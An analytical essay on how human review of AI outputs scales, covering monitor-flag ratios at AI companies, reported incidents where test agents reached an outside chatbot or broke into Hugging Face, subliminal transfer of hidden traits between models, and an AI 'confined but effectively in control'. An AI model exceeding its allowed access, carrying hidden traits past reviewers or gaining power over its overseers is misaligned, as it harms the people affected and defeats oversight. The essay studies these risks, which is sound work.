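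A more accurate AI system can create more work for staff, as in the search for security flaws in software. Suppose a system reports 1,000 suspected flaws in a month, and staff take three hours to check each one before telling anybody outside the team. If 300 are real and each takes 20 hours to fix, the staff need 3,000 hours for checking and 6,000 for repairs. If a better system's 1,000 reports were all real, checking would take the same time, but repairs would take 20,000 hours. The extra work is worth doing, because attackers might otherwise find the flaws first. But the company can't safely publish a report until the repair is ready, so the more accurate system leaves more reports waiting.

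The argument is weaker for ordinary questions. When a reviewer approves a correct answer about methadone, the software sends it and nobody has to do anything more. Most of the response work comes from rejected answers, and a more accurate system produces fewer of them. So whether accuracy reduces the load depends on what people do with an approved output.

Accuracy can also fail to keep up with volume. In one of Naito's examples, AI triples the number of applications to a regulator while better screening halves its error rate. Harmful approvals still rise by half, because 3 × 0.5 = 1.5.

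### Why compound growth overtakes hiring

Most companies would respond to a growing load by hiring. Naito shows that steady hiring can't keep up if the load grows by a constant percentage each year. Let the load today be W₀ hours, and let it grow at a rate g, so that after t years it is

W(t) = W₀ × (1 + g)ᵗ

Suppose the company starts with s times the capacity it needs, and each year adds a fraction a of its original capacity. Its capacity after t years is

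C(t) = s × W₀ × (1 + a × t)

The load catches up when the two are equal. Dividing both by W₀ and taking logarithms gives

t × ln(1 + g) = ln(s) + ln(1 + a × t)

The left side rises linearly with t, while the right side rises only logarithmically. A rising straight line eventually overtakes any logarithm, so the load exceeds capacity in finite time however large s and a are. The two sides cross only once, because the left side minus the right starts out negative and its curve always bends upwards.

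Suppose a company has twice the review capacity it needs (s = 2) and its load grows by 30 per cent a year (g = 0.30). If it never hires anyone, the load catches up with capacity after ln 2 / ln 1.3 ≈ 0.693 / 0.262 ≈ 2.6 years. If it hires enough reviewers to add 10 per cent of its original capacity each year (a = 0.10), the load catches up about 15 months later, after about 3.9 years, since 1.3^3.9 and 2 × (1 + 0.39) are both about 2.78.

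Spare capacity appears only inside a logarithm in the equation, so doubling it again adds only 2.6 years. Cutting the growth rate from 30 to 15 per cent nearly doubles the time available, from 2.6 to 5.0 years, without any extra reviewers. Hiring can keep up permanently only if the staff grows by at least the same percentage each year as the load. At 30 per cent a year, a team of 167 would have to grow to about 2,300 in ten years.

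The algebra is correct, but nobody has fitted the model to a real institution. Naito calls the inequality an "uncalibrated hypothesis", and the 30 per cent is only an illustration. No load grows at 30 per cent forever, so the model is useful for planning the next few years but not for predicting that human review must fail. The evidence for growing volume is much better than the evidence about reading time. Naito cites Kusumegi and colleagues, who found that scientists who began using language models produced between 23.7 and 89.3 per cent more papers, depending on their field and background. This is a one-time increase for each author. Nobody has measured whether L rises.

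### Floods of papers and patents

A better estimate of growth comes from arXiv, where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers before peer review. Volunteer moderators check that each paper is suitable, though less closely than a journal's referees would. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Submissions therefore grew by about 10 per cent a year for eight years, then by about 40 per cent a year for two. Moderators with twice the capacity they needed could have kept up for seven and a half years at the old rate, but only for about two at the new one. In the artificial intelligence section, submissions rose more than sixfold in two years, according to the news site The Insider. At that rate, the same spare capacity would last about nine months.

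The extra papers also create work besides reading them. September's submissions led to almost 9,000 requests for help from staff and moderators, more than one for every five papers.

Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has limited each person to two submissions a month. According to The Insider, rejected papers count towards the limit because moderators spend time on them too, and a paper with several authors counts only for the one who uploads it. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) pointed out that large collaborations can get around the limit by taking turns uploading. Five colleagues who write everything together can still submit ten papers a month.

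Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that arXiv received 42,000 papers in October, about 4 per cent more than in September, despite a limit on how many each author can submit. One month is too short to judge the policy, and the number might have been higher without it. But a limit per person caps the total only if the number of people is also limited. It doesn't reduce submissions from newcomers or from the many researchers who used to submit nothing in most months and now submit one paper. The limit may still help the moderators. The chair of arXiv's editorial advisory council says that a fairly small group of authors sends many poor papers and takes up a disproportionate amount of the moderators' time.

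Other measures restrict what people may send instead of how often. In 2025 arXiv's computer science section stopped taking review articles and position papers that hadn't already passed peer review, and The Decoder reports that it may extend the rule to other fields. This moves the reading to journals, which have their own queues. arXiv can also suspend authors for a year for submitting unchecked AI output if there is "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation", such as citations to papers that don't exist (CERN Courier, 2026). That should deter careless authors, but a moderator still has to find the evidence. SocArXiv, a smaller server for the social sciences, stopped accepting most papers about AI for about three months from November 2025. Its director, Cohen (2026), says the pause was meant to relieve the moderators and give them time to write a policy.

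Peer reviewers seem to be under similar pressure. Naito cites an estimate reported in *Nature* that AI wrote 21 per cent of the reviews for ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference, without human contribution. Naito also cites Russinovich and colleagues, who found that about one in twenty papers accepted at two other leading conferences in 2025 contained at least two references that were probably invented. A referee could have caught these references by looking them up. Neither figure proves that overload was the cause, since a referee with enough time may also prefer to let a chatbot do the work.

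Patent applications in Japan reached 82,188 in December 2025, about 2.7 times the previous month's number, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. The surge shows that an office may not have time to recruit, because the applications arrived within weeks and examiners take years to train. One month of data is not evidence of long-term growth.

### What happened when code review doubled

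The most detailed record of overloaded human review comes from a software company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. The company's engineers submit changes to a program as a "pull request", which a colleague normally reviews before the changes become part of the product. In June 2025 the chief technology officer asked for twice as many pull requests per engineer within a year, with the help of AI.

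The company reached its target after ten months. Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, the average developer's output rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. More people were also writing code, so the total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold. The number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so the average reviewer had about twice as much to review.

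| | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests that a person approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Pull requests that an AI system reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

The company's engineers therefore left more changes unread and read the rest less carefully, two of the outcomes that the inequality predicts. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month both before and after, while the number approved without comment roughly doubled. Three a month looks very much like a fixed capacity for careful review, with reviewers approving the rest in silence. Some silent approvals may still follow a careful reading, since a good change needs no comment.

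L probably rose too, since the median change grew from 35 lines to 61. Reviewers had more changes to read, and the changes were typically longer.

But He and colleagues found no sign that quality fell. Engineers didn't reverse a larger share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps the AI reviewers made up for the missing human ones, or perhaps the human reviews had never caught much. The damage may also not have shown up yet, since engineers reverse a change only when someone notices that it is faulty, and a security hole can go unnoticed for years. He and colleagues regard their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, and the data support no stronger conclusion. The company gave its engineers unlimited access to AI tools and had unusually favourable conditions for using them, so other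 companies may not see the same increase in output.

The evidence from public software projects is less clear. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organisations that develop AI. People reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests with no trace of AI, a share that had hardly changed since early 2024. For pull requests with traces of AI, the share was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. This gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few very active people account for it. The share fell below 30 per cent for "fleet operators", apparently the study's term for people who run many AI agents at once. But colleagues were already reviewing these people's work less in early 2024, before such agents were in use, when the share was only about 50 per cent.

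*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most AI-assisted pull requests in open-source projects closed without explicit review. AI-assisted pull requests from contributors with little ownership of the code got less scrutiny and faster approval than those from core members. The pattern was reversed for changes written without AI. It makes sense to check newcomers' work more closely, so these projects seem to have relaxed review for the wrong contributors.

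### Fifty transcripts out of 100,000

AI companies have the same problem when they supervise their own AI agents. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, combines figures that Anthropic had published about its most-used internal platform. Automatic monitors there flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agents' work each week, and people read about 50. The monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand, which implies a total of 50 to 100 million a week.

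Reviewers read these transcripts after the agents have acted, so this is monitoring rather than a check before release. The figures still show how far the volume of output can exceed what people can read. At six minutes each, reading 50 to 100 million transcripts would take 5 to 10 million hours a week, which is full-time work for about 170,000 to 330,000 reviewers. No company will hire that many, so software has to do most of the sifting.

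The ratio of 50 to 100,000 doesn't by itself show that anything dangerous gets through. Other AI systems filter and summarise the flagged transcripts before people see any. If they filter perfectly and only 50 transcripts a week matter, then reviewing 50 is enough. Outsiders can't tell whether this is the case, and Anthropic may not know either. It "did not run extensive evaluations" of the summaries or the human review, according to the passage that Pistillo and colleagues quote. The Apollo report recommends planting known faults among the transcripts, which would measure how many the whole process misses.

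Pistillo and colleagues also warn that an incident producing 5,000 flags could take years to clear at 50 a week, though they acknowledge that reviewers might speed up. The estimate treats the current rate of review as the maximum. If a transcript takes an hour to read, 167 people could read all 5,000 in a week, and a large company could probably find that many people in an emergency. However, an agent can do a great deal of harm in that week, unlike an answer that is held back until someone reviews it.

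Other steps may take longer than reading. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had found a way to reach an outside chatbot. The monitor flagged this within 15 minutes, a person started reading three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the run two and a half hours after that. More reviewers would have saved at most the three minutes before someone started reading.

### Remedies that buy time and remedies that slow growth

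Under Naito's equation, a proposed remedy either changes the level of the load or capacity once, or changes how fast the load grows. The table applies this distinction to the earlier example, in which capacity starts at twice the load and the load grows by 30 per cent a year. Capacity stays fixed unless noted.

| Remedy | What it changes | Years until overload |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 2.6 |
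| Add 10% of the original staff each year | Capacity, by a fixed amount a year | 3.9 |
| Charge a fee that deters a quarter of requests | Level of load | 3.7 |
| Hire twice as many reviewers at once | Level of capacity | 5.3 |
| Read only the riskiest half of answers | Level of load | 5.3 |
| Increase staff by 20% every year | Growth of capacity | 8.7 |
| Cap total answers, but each takes 10% longer every year | Growth of load | 7.3 |
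| Cap total answers, with reading time constant | Growth of load | Never |

Hiring more reviewers is the most obvious remedy and has the fewest side effects, but the reviewers have to be good. The difference between experienced and inexperienced radiologists suggests that a company that doubles its staff by lowering its standards may gain little. Tools that help people read faster, including AI critics and automatic reviewers, also raise capacity once. If the tools keep improving, they might make capacity compound, which recruitment could never do. Naito rightly replies that someone has to verify the software, but checking a reviewing tool on a few thousand test cases takes far less time than reading millions of answers.

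Under **risk-based sampling**, reviewers read every answer in the dangerous classes and only a sample of the rest. In the table, this has exactly the same effect as doubling the staff, and it costs much less. It can also slow the growth of the reviewers' workload if the harmless classes are growing fastest. For example, requests for menu translations might double every year while questions about opioid doses, which must all be read, rise by only 5 per cent. But nobody vets the unsampled answers before release. Reviewers may learn from a sample that one menu translation in a hundred is wrong, but the wrong ones outside the sample still reach users.

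**Caps on submissions** slow growth only if they limit the total, as arXiv's experience suggests. They also encourage people to put more into each submission. A patent applicant allowed one application a month may ask an AI system for fifty claims when three would have been enough, and an examiner has to compare every claim with every earlier invention cited. Naito argues that L may then rise until V × L exceeds capacity, even though V looks under control. At a gate, a user limited to ten questions a day might similarly ask for ten long reports. Limiting reviewer minutes per user would prevent this better than limiting questions.

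**Charging for review** has a long record in patent law, which shows that people respond to a price by changing whatever it doesn't cover. The European Patent Office charges extra for each claim after the fifteenth and each page after the thirty-fifth. When it introduced higher charges for additional claims in 2008, applicants filed fewer claims but kept the same breadth of protection. Where patent offices charge for extra claims but effectively not for length, applications have been getting longer for two decades.

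To make this harder, Naito proposes a score that multiplies several countable features. Each feature is divided by its median in past submissions, and anything below the median counts as 1. An application with twice the median number of claims, pages and references scores 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. Nobody has to judge the application's content, and applicants who reduce one feature tend to increase another. Applicants above a threshold would have to wait at an office that checks their identity, for perhaps two hours multiplied by how far they exceed the threshold. Naito prefers waiting to fees because a rich company can pay any number of fees, but would need a real person to wait for each application.

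This would be a strange way to run a patent office. Naito doesn't recommend it as it stands and offers it only as proof that the requirements can be met together. It would be hardest on disabled people and those who live far away. It also wouldn't deter anybody with much to gain. If a submission is worth 10,000 to someone whose time costs 30 an hour, and its score doubles the waiting time, the basic wait would have to exceed 166 hours to deter them.

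In Naito's simulations, the score and a limit on submissions together delay overload by a median of three years compared with hiring alone. The advantage mostly disappears if applicants learn to beat the score within about six years, and Naito thinks they might need only one or two with AI. The limit on submissions is more durable because it works whether or not applicants learn to beat the score. Even with both measures in place, capacity covers only half of the demand after ten years in the median simulation. All of these results depend on the model's assumed ranges.

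**Asking the AI fewer questions** reduces V, and keeping to a fixed daily number stops V from growing. It also leaves fewer chances for a disastrous answer, which is why Turchin recommended it. However, the company loses the useful answers it would have received to the questions it doesn't ask.

### Why a developer can cap output and a journal can't

A journal doesn't control the AI systems used to write its submissions. Anyone with a chatbot can produce a manuscript in an afternoon, and the journal can only decide what to do with it afterwards. The journal can refuse to read some submissions, but it can't tell which ones to refuse without reading them. A blanket limit on submissions also hurts an author who spent three years on fieldwork and used no AI.

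Public bodies have even less freedom to limit how much they review. A court could hardly refuse to hear a dispute because it had already heard too many that month. In 2007 the United States patent office adopted a rule that limited applicants to 25 claims unless they gave a special justification, but it withdrew the rule in 2009 after opponents challenged it in court.

A company that runs its own AI system decides how many answers the system produces. If its reviewers have 1,002 hours a day and each answer takes six minutes to review, it can let the system answer 10,020 questions and then stop until the next day, so there are never more answers than the reviewers can read. Naito recognises a similar exception for hospitals whose doctors use AI for diagnosis, since the number of diagnoses depends on a caseload that the hospital controls. The public can still send any number of questions, but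 an unanswered question takes no reviewer's time, provided that software does the counting.

If a company limits its answers to the number its reviewers can read, demand can still outgrow that limit. If demand equals review capacity today and grows by 30 per cent a year while capacity stays the same, the company can answer about 27 per cent of questions after five years and 7 per cent after ten. It has to decide who gets an answer, by price, by lottery or by the importance of the question. Leaving some questions unanswered is still better than pretending to review everything, because users then know they have to look elsewhere instead of believing that somebody has checked an answer nobody read.

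The company also has strong reasons not to use its freedom. Suppose a research project takes 100 hours, of which 20 are human review, and AI does the other 80 hours' work ten times faster. The project now takes 28 hours, 20 of them review. Even a much faster AI could not bring the total below 20, so anyone who wants more speed will look for ways to cut the review. Pistillo and colleagues expect competition to push AI companies to do this, and they quote Anthropic's own estimate that its Claude sessions spend around 80 per cent of the time waiting for a person. A company that limits its output to what its reviewers can read may also lose customers to a rival that has no reviewers. The limit would then protect the quality of the company's own answers, but it might not protect the customers who left and now receive unreviewed ones.

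## What does a review gate leave uncovered?

Even if a company's reviewers judge every answer correctly, people can still come to harm in five ways. Harm can come from actions the system takes while it works, from its use inside the company, from combinations of answers, and from traits that pass from one model to another through text. Customers can also move to a company without a review gate and get unreviewed answers. None of these requires an AI to persuade a reviewer or a filter to fail.

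### Actions that aren't answers

A review gate controls text on its way to a user. An AI system with tools can also run programs, search the web and send messages before it finishes writing. Suppose the system looks up a drug interaction on a public website while answering the pharmacist's question about methadone. The search request is also an output, and it reaches the website's owners before any reviewer sees it. If it describes the patient's illnesses, the company has distributed private information, and the specialist who later approves a correct dose may never find out.

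Other actions do far more damage. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* calls the incident "OpenAI's breach".

A company can extend its review gate to some actions by holding a payment or a message until someone approves it. But an agent may take hundreds of steps to finish one task, and nobody can approve them all carefully. For the steps nobody approves, the company has to limit what the system can reach. It could give the system a stored copy of the medical literature instead of web access, and run the system's programs on a closed network. Live monitoring can then catch some of what those limits don't prevent.

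### Use inside the company

The most advanced future systems will first be used inside the companies that build them, according to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025). A gate between the system and the public does nothing during that period. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) adds that internal use often differs from public use in the system's settings, its access to the company's own computers and the importance of its work. Outsiders notice when a public system goes wrong, and the company often responds, but nobody outside the company sees what goes wrong internally.

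Engineers might use a new AI system to write part of the software that delivers approved answers. A mistake in that code could send out answers that reviewers had correctly rejected.

A company could also review outputs before its own staff see them, but internal use can produce far more text than people can read, as it does on Anthropic's platform. Reviewers would do better to focus on the few changes where a mistake is hard to undo, such as those to the gate's own software, to security systems or to the training of the next model. For everything else, the company needs restricted permissions and automatic monitoring. It should also test a new system for dangerous behaviour before staff start using it. *Internal Deployment Gaps* points out that drug companies already work this way, because they must submit trial plans to the regulator before testing begins.

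### Correct answers that do harm together

Suppose one reviewer approves the right dose of methadone for a patient, and another approves a suitable antibiotic for the same patient's infection. Some antibiotics raise the amount of methadone in the blood, so the two treatments may be dangerous together even though each answer was correct for the question asked.

Someone may also deliberately collect harmless answers to work out something the company would refuse to tell them. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024) argues that tests that judge one answer at a time miss this risk. It proposes limiting how much forbidden information a whole series of answers can be expected to reveal. One way to enforce the limit is to withhold some answers at random, more often when they could reveal more. The limit is guaranteed only for a certain number of questions, and people with innocent questions also lose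 some answers.

Reviewers can't compare every answer with every other, because a day's 10,000 answers form about 50 million pairs. They can compare answers about the same patient or for the same customer, so the company should show them the earlier ones. The company also needs to limit what each customer can obtain in total, and for medical advice it needs a doctor who knows all of the patient's treatments. None of these measures covers answers that the customer got from another company.

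An AI can also gain power by giving good advice. *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (Sotala, 2018) describes an AI that is "confined but effectively in control". Officially it only advises a corporation, but its advice has never been wrong, and nobody wants to risk their job by going against it. Reviewers would approve each recommendation, and their approval would give managers another reason to follow it. The company could reduce this dependence by making some important decisions without the AI.

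### Traits that no reader can see

Developers also use AI outputs to train other models. Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that a "student" model trained on text from a "teacher" model can acquire a trait that the text never mentions, an effect they call subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes and repeats the procedure. The researchers tell a teacher that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They use software to delete every reply that contains anything except numbers and separators, then train a student on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it answers "cat" more often than it did before training.

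Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and for some animals in Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba. Nief and colleagues used 10,000 number lists for each student. A reviewer who read all of them would have found nothing wrong, because they were harmless as lists of numbers.

In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, the teacher and student had to share a base model, the model from which both started. A simplified calculation shows why this matters. Let θ stand for the base model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and suppose that extra training has changed the teacher's weights to θ + a, where a is small. For any input, the teacher's output then differs from the base model's by about Ja, where J records how quickly each output changes with each weight. The student starts at θ. One small training step that reduces the squared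 difference between its output and the teacher's changes its weights by

b = η JᵀJa

where η sets the size of the step. The overlap between the student's change and the teacher's is

a · b = η ‖Ja‖²

This is never negative, so the step moves the student towards the teacher or has no effect in that direction, even when the input is a list of numbers. If the student starts from different weights, *Ja* no longer describes the gap between the two models, and the result doesn't follow. The calculation also doesn't guarantee that the student will pick up a particular trait, because *a* includes everything that changed in the teacher.

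A later replication shows that a preference passes from teacher to student much more readily when they share a base model, but that a shared base model isn't necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained small models from the Pythia and OLMo families on number lists from teachers that preferred a particular animal. Control students learned from a teacher without the preference. They then counted the students whose preference for the animal was stronger than that of every control student.

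| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise in preference among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

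The medians leave out students that didn't beat the controls, so the typical effect between different models is smaller still. The strongest transfer between different models often came after long training that also damaged the student's command of language. But Tang and colleagues also trained students on the probabilities the teacher gives to each possible next token. With this method, students also acquired the preference from teachers with different starting weights or training data, and sharing a model gave no consistent advantage.

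Changing the text before training is not a reliable remedy. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites experiments in which shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the replies destroyed the signal. But when Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that had the same overall frequencies, 40 to 92 per cent of the effect remained in Pythia models and 5 to 36 per cent in OLMo models, so frequencies alone can carry a preference.

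Nief and colleagues regard the effect as fragile. In their experiments it appeared only with LoRA, a method that saves compute by training a small add-on to a model, and disappeared when they trained all of the model's weights. Tang and colleagues did find it when they trained all the weights of a very small model, so full training doesn't always remove the effect, though it may in larger models.

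The effect also depends on the instruction that precedes a question, so testing can easily miss it. Nief and colleagues trained one Qwen student on lists from a teacher model that favoured wolves, using an opening instruction that identified the student as ChatGPT. With the same instruction, 97.9 per cent of the student's answers about animals mentioned wolves. With Qwen's default instruction, only 0.9 per cent did, down from 8.9 per cent before training. Someone who tested only with the default instruction would have concluded that the student avoided mentioning wolves.

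Approving a text for people to read therefore doesn't show that it is safe for training another model. These experiments mostly concern favourite animals, and a hidden aim might not pass on as easily. Still, a company should treat training as a separate use that needs its own approval, and the gate can help by recording which model wrote each output. The main safeguards are to avoid training on text from an untrusted model, especially one with the same base model as the student, and to test the student under the instructions it will have in use. Testers should also look for related traits, since *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students often acquire them. They should trace the text back through earlier models as well, because in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), a trait that reached the first student faded only slowly as each student taught the next.

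### How long can one company keep knowledge back?

Some developers publish their models' weights, and anyone can then run these open-weight models without a review gate. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that from January to May 2026 the best open models were on average only four months behind the best closed ones on an index that combines many tests. Here, an open model counts as level if the closed one isn't significantly better. If the open model has to score higher, the lag is six months. The real lag may be longer, because open models tend to do worse on tests whose questions are private, and because companies don't always release their best systems.

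According to Epoch AI, an open model of similar ability appears an average of four months after a company releases its model. With that lag, reviewers who withhold a dangerous answer on release day delay the knowledge by four months. If the question first comes up three months after release, they delay it by only one month. If such questions are spread evenly over the four months, the average delay is two months.

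These figures are rough because the index measures general ability. An open model may already be able to answer a particular question, or may take much longer to learn how. If an answer depends on private data, such as unpublished laboratory results, a company can withhold it for as long as the data stay private. Anyone who steals the company's model weights can get its answers immediately, so protecting the weights matters as much as vetting the answers.

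Estimates for computer security are similar. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, estimates that open models lag the frontier by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives 6 to 7 months as of October. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, agrees with a warning from the Five Eyes security agencies, which he takes to mean that nobody can now restrict powerful hacking abilities to well-meaning users. This is true of the abilities closed models had in early 2026, but premature for those of the newest closed models. CAISI, a US government body that tests AI models, judged the open model GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

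AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare. Fixing the 300 real software flaws in the earlier example takes 6,000 hours, which about ten engineers could do in four months. Holding back the reports for that long would be useful even if an open model could find the same flaws the day after the four months ended. But publishing a fix can reveal the flaw. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, after the fixes were public but before users had received them. Reviewers should therefore consider when users will receive a fix, as well as whether it works.

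Nobody can add a review gate to an open model after its release. AISI points out that once the weights are public, the developer can't monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model, and users can often remove its training to refuse harmful requests. Reviewers therefore have to vet the model before release, when they must judge everything it might write instead of one answer. Keeping a model closed also has a drawback, because defenders use open models too. According to The Next Web, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents.

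### Is it enough to contain one system?

In an online discussion, *Focus on technical solutions to x-risk rather than political or societal*, Sotala argues that an AI that stays in its box is no safeguard if other people have reasons to let theirs out. His earlier essay lists reasons such as profit, competition, crime, moral conviction, confidence that the AI is safe, and the desperation of someone close to death. Solving the technical problem of containment does not remove these reasons.

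Another participant replies that useful researchers on oracle AI already know this, accept that it would be disastrous for several organisations to have oracles for long, and are asking what one organisation could achieve with the only oracle for six months. Sotala answers that the well-known papers by Chalmers, by Yampolskiy, and by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom don't say so, and discuss only whether containment is feasible. The participant suggests that researchers avoid saying it publicly because it sounds like "trust us, you need to let us run the universe".

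Sotala's main point still holds, since the reply supports containment only during a temporary lead. Open models also lag by less than six months on average, and rival companies with closed models may be even closer.

"Useless" is too strong for an ordinary review gate, however. A gate that catches wrong doses of methadone protects the company's own patients whatever its rivals do. The argument is much stronger for deliberate misuse, because someone who wants a dangerous answer can ask every system in turn. If n companies have systems that can produce the answer, and company i's gate stops it with probability dᵢ, independently of the others, the chance that at least one releases it is

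1 − d₁ × d₂ × … × dₙ

If five companies each have a gate that stops a harmful output 95 per cent of the time, the chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent. If one of the companies has no gate, the chance is 100 per cent, however good the other four gates are. The other four would prevent more of this harm by getting that company to adopt a gate than by hiring more reviewers, but they have no authority over it.

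## Who decides what is released, and who is accountable?

Reviewers at a gate read every answer before its users do, and only they read the ones they hold back, which gives them an advantage over everyone else. Suppose they withhold a forecast that a bank will fail, to avoid starting a run on it. A reviewer who believes the forecast can still sell her shares in the bank. Withholding the forecast makes it more valuable to her, since nobody else can act on it. The gate doesn't prevent the sale, because it only controls which answers are distributed.

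A company can forbid reviewers from trading on what they read, record who opens each answer held for review, and require two people to unlock the most sensitive ones. These rules restrain employees but not the people who run the company, who can change the rules or ask the system their own questions.

In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom warned about a much larger version of this problem, in which the first group to hold a superintelligent oracle AI could gain great power over everyone else. Without letting the oracle out of its box, the group could ask it how to win an election or corner a market, check that the answer was sound, and tell nobody. A gate that worked perfectly would even help the group, because its rivals would never see the oracle's best answers.

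### Could the public vote on the questions?

As a safeguard, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom suggested that the group publish its questions in advance and ask only those that a supermajority votes for. If the threshold were two thirds, a faction with more than a third of the votes could block a question about how to defeat it, but a faction with only a tenth would need allies to do so.

Publishing the questions can itself do harm. A hospital can't publish a question about a named patient. A company that published a question about whether a particular encryption program has a flaw would tell attackers where to look, weeks before anyone could fix it. The group could instead add random characters to each question so that nobody can test guesses, publish a cryptographic digest of the result immediately, and reveal both the question and the characters later. The public could then confirm that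 nobody had altered the question, but couldn't vote on it beforehand. The digests also wouldn't prove that the group had asked nothing else.

Voting is also slow. Nobody could vote on 10,000 questions a day, and even one vote might take weeks, which is too long during an epidemic. Voting is more practical for a few major questions, such as how to redesign the world economy, where a delay of some months matters little and secrecy isn't needed.

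Even then, voters approve a question without knowing the answer. People who vote for a question about cheaper fertiliser can't know that the answer will also explain how to make an explosive. The vote controls only what the oracle's owners may ask, so someone still has to read the answer before releasing it.

### What do held answers cost?

The most serious objection to a gate is that people may die while they wait for an answer. Suppose a new treatment would save b lives a day, but there is a probability p that it has a hidden defect that would kill D people. If reviewers detect such a defect with probability d, a review that takes t days saves p × d × D lives on average and costs b × t. The review is worth the delay only if

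t < p × d × D / b

For example, the treatment might save 100 lives a day but have a 5 per cent chance of a defect that would kill 50,000 people. If reviewers would catch the defect 80 per cent of the time, the longest worthwhile review is 20 days. If the defect could kill five million people, the limit rises to 2,000 days, or more than five years. These numbers are invented, and the formula leaves out sound treatments that reviewers wrongly reject, but the example shows why a single waiting time for all answers would be a mistake.

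Holding back answers can also prevent discoveries. If reviewers hold a correct proof for a year, nobody can say what other mathematicians would have discovered with it in that time.

The harm from holding back a sound answer is easy to overlook. If an AI answer gives a wrong methadone ratio and a patient dies, investigators can trace the death to the answer, but if a patient stays in pain because reviewers held a sound answer, probably nobody will connect the two. Reviewers therefore have more to fear from releasing a wrong answer than from holding a sound one, and may hold too many.

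A company can correct for this by publishing how many answers it holds in each class, for what reasons, for how long, and how many it later releases. The total alone would be misleading. In the worked example, reviewers stop 538 answers each day, which might look like 538 dangers avoided, although most of those answers are fine. Someone who re-examined a random 100 of them would find about 93 good ones, enough to put the true share of good answers between roughly 86 and 97 per cent. Measuring excessive caution therefore takes much less work than measuring a low rate of false releases.

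Each hold should also have a written reason and a deadline by which a more senior panel must decide. Missing the deadline shouldn't release the answer automatically.

### Whose views should decide?

Reviewers may also hold answers because they dislike the conclusions. Suppose an AI system writes 1,000 accurate answers in favour of a pension reform and 1,000 accurate answers against it. If reviewers hold 5 per cent of the answers in favour and 20 per cent of the answers against, the public sees 950 in favour and 800 against. Every released answer is accurate, but together they make the case for the reform look stronger than it is.

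The best protection is to keep the grounds for holding an answer narrow. Reviewers with very different politics can probably agree on whether an answer explains how to make a nerve agent, but not on whether it is "bad for society". But narrow criteria miss harms that nobody thought to list. To catch such harms, a company could let reviewers hold an answer temporarily on new grounds, as long as a panel soon decides whether to add those grounds to the published list.

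Appeals can correct some of the remaining mistakes. Laux describes Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the removal of posts from Facebook and Instagram. In 2022 the board restored a cartoon about the Colombian police that Meta's partly automated system had removed. Appealing against a review gate is harder. The person who posted the cartoon knew what was in it, but the pharmacist has never seen the held answer about methadone, so he can't argue that it was correct. He needs someone who can read the answer and whose job is to argue for releasing it.

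Outside reviewers can also help, especially on a panel whose members disagree. Laux compares this to a jury, where twelve people are harder to corrupt than one. Such a panel is better for disputes about values than a team that one company has hired and trained, but adding reviewers is risky when the output contains weapons instructions, because each reviewer could leak them.

Reviewers' effect on what a society believes is harder to correct than any single decision they make. If most people learn about politics and ethics from AI systems, the answers that reviewers release will shape the arguments people later make. People who learn that certain questions never get an answer may stop asking them. If reviewers also withhold arguments against their own criteria, they can shield a mistaken criterion from criticism.

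A company can reduce this danger by never holding back criticism of the gate, and by requiring reviewers to identify a false statement or a specific dangerous instruction before holding back any other output. An unexpected conclusion that readers may find persuasive would not be enough. This rule would let some manipulation through, such as misleading omissions. But on moral questions, where people disagree about which kinds of reasoning are reliable, reviewers can't dependably tell manipulation from a good argument.

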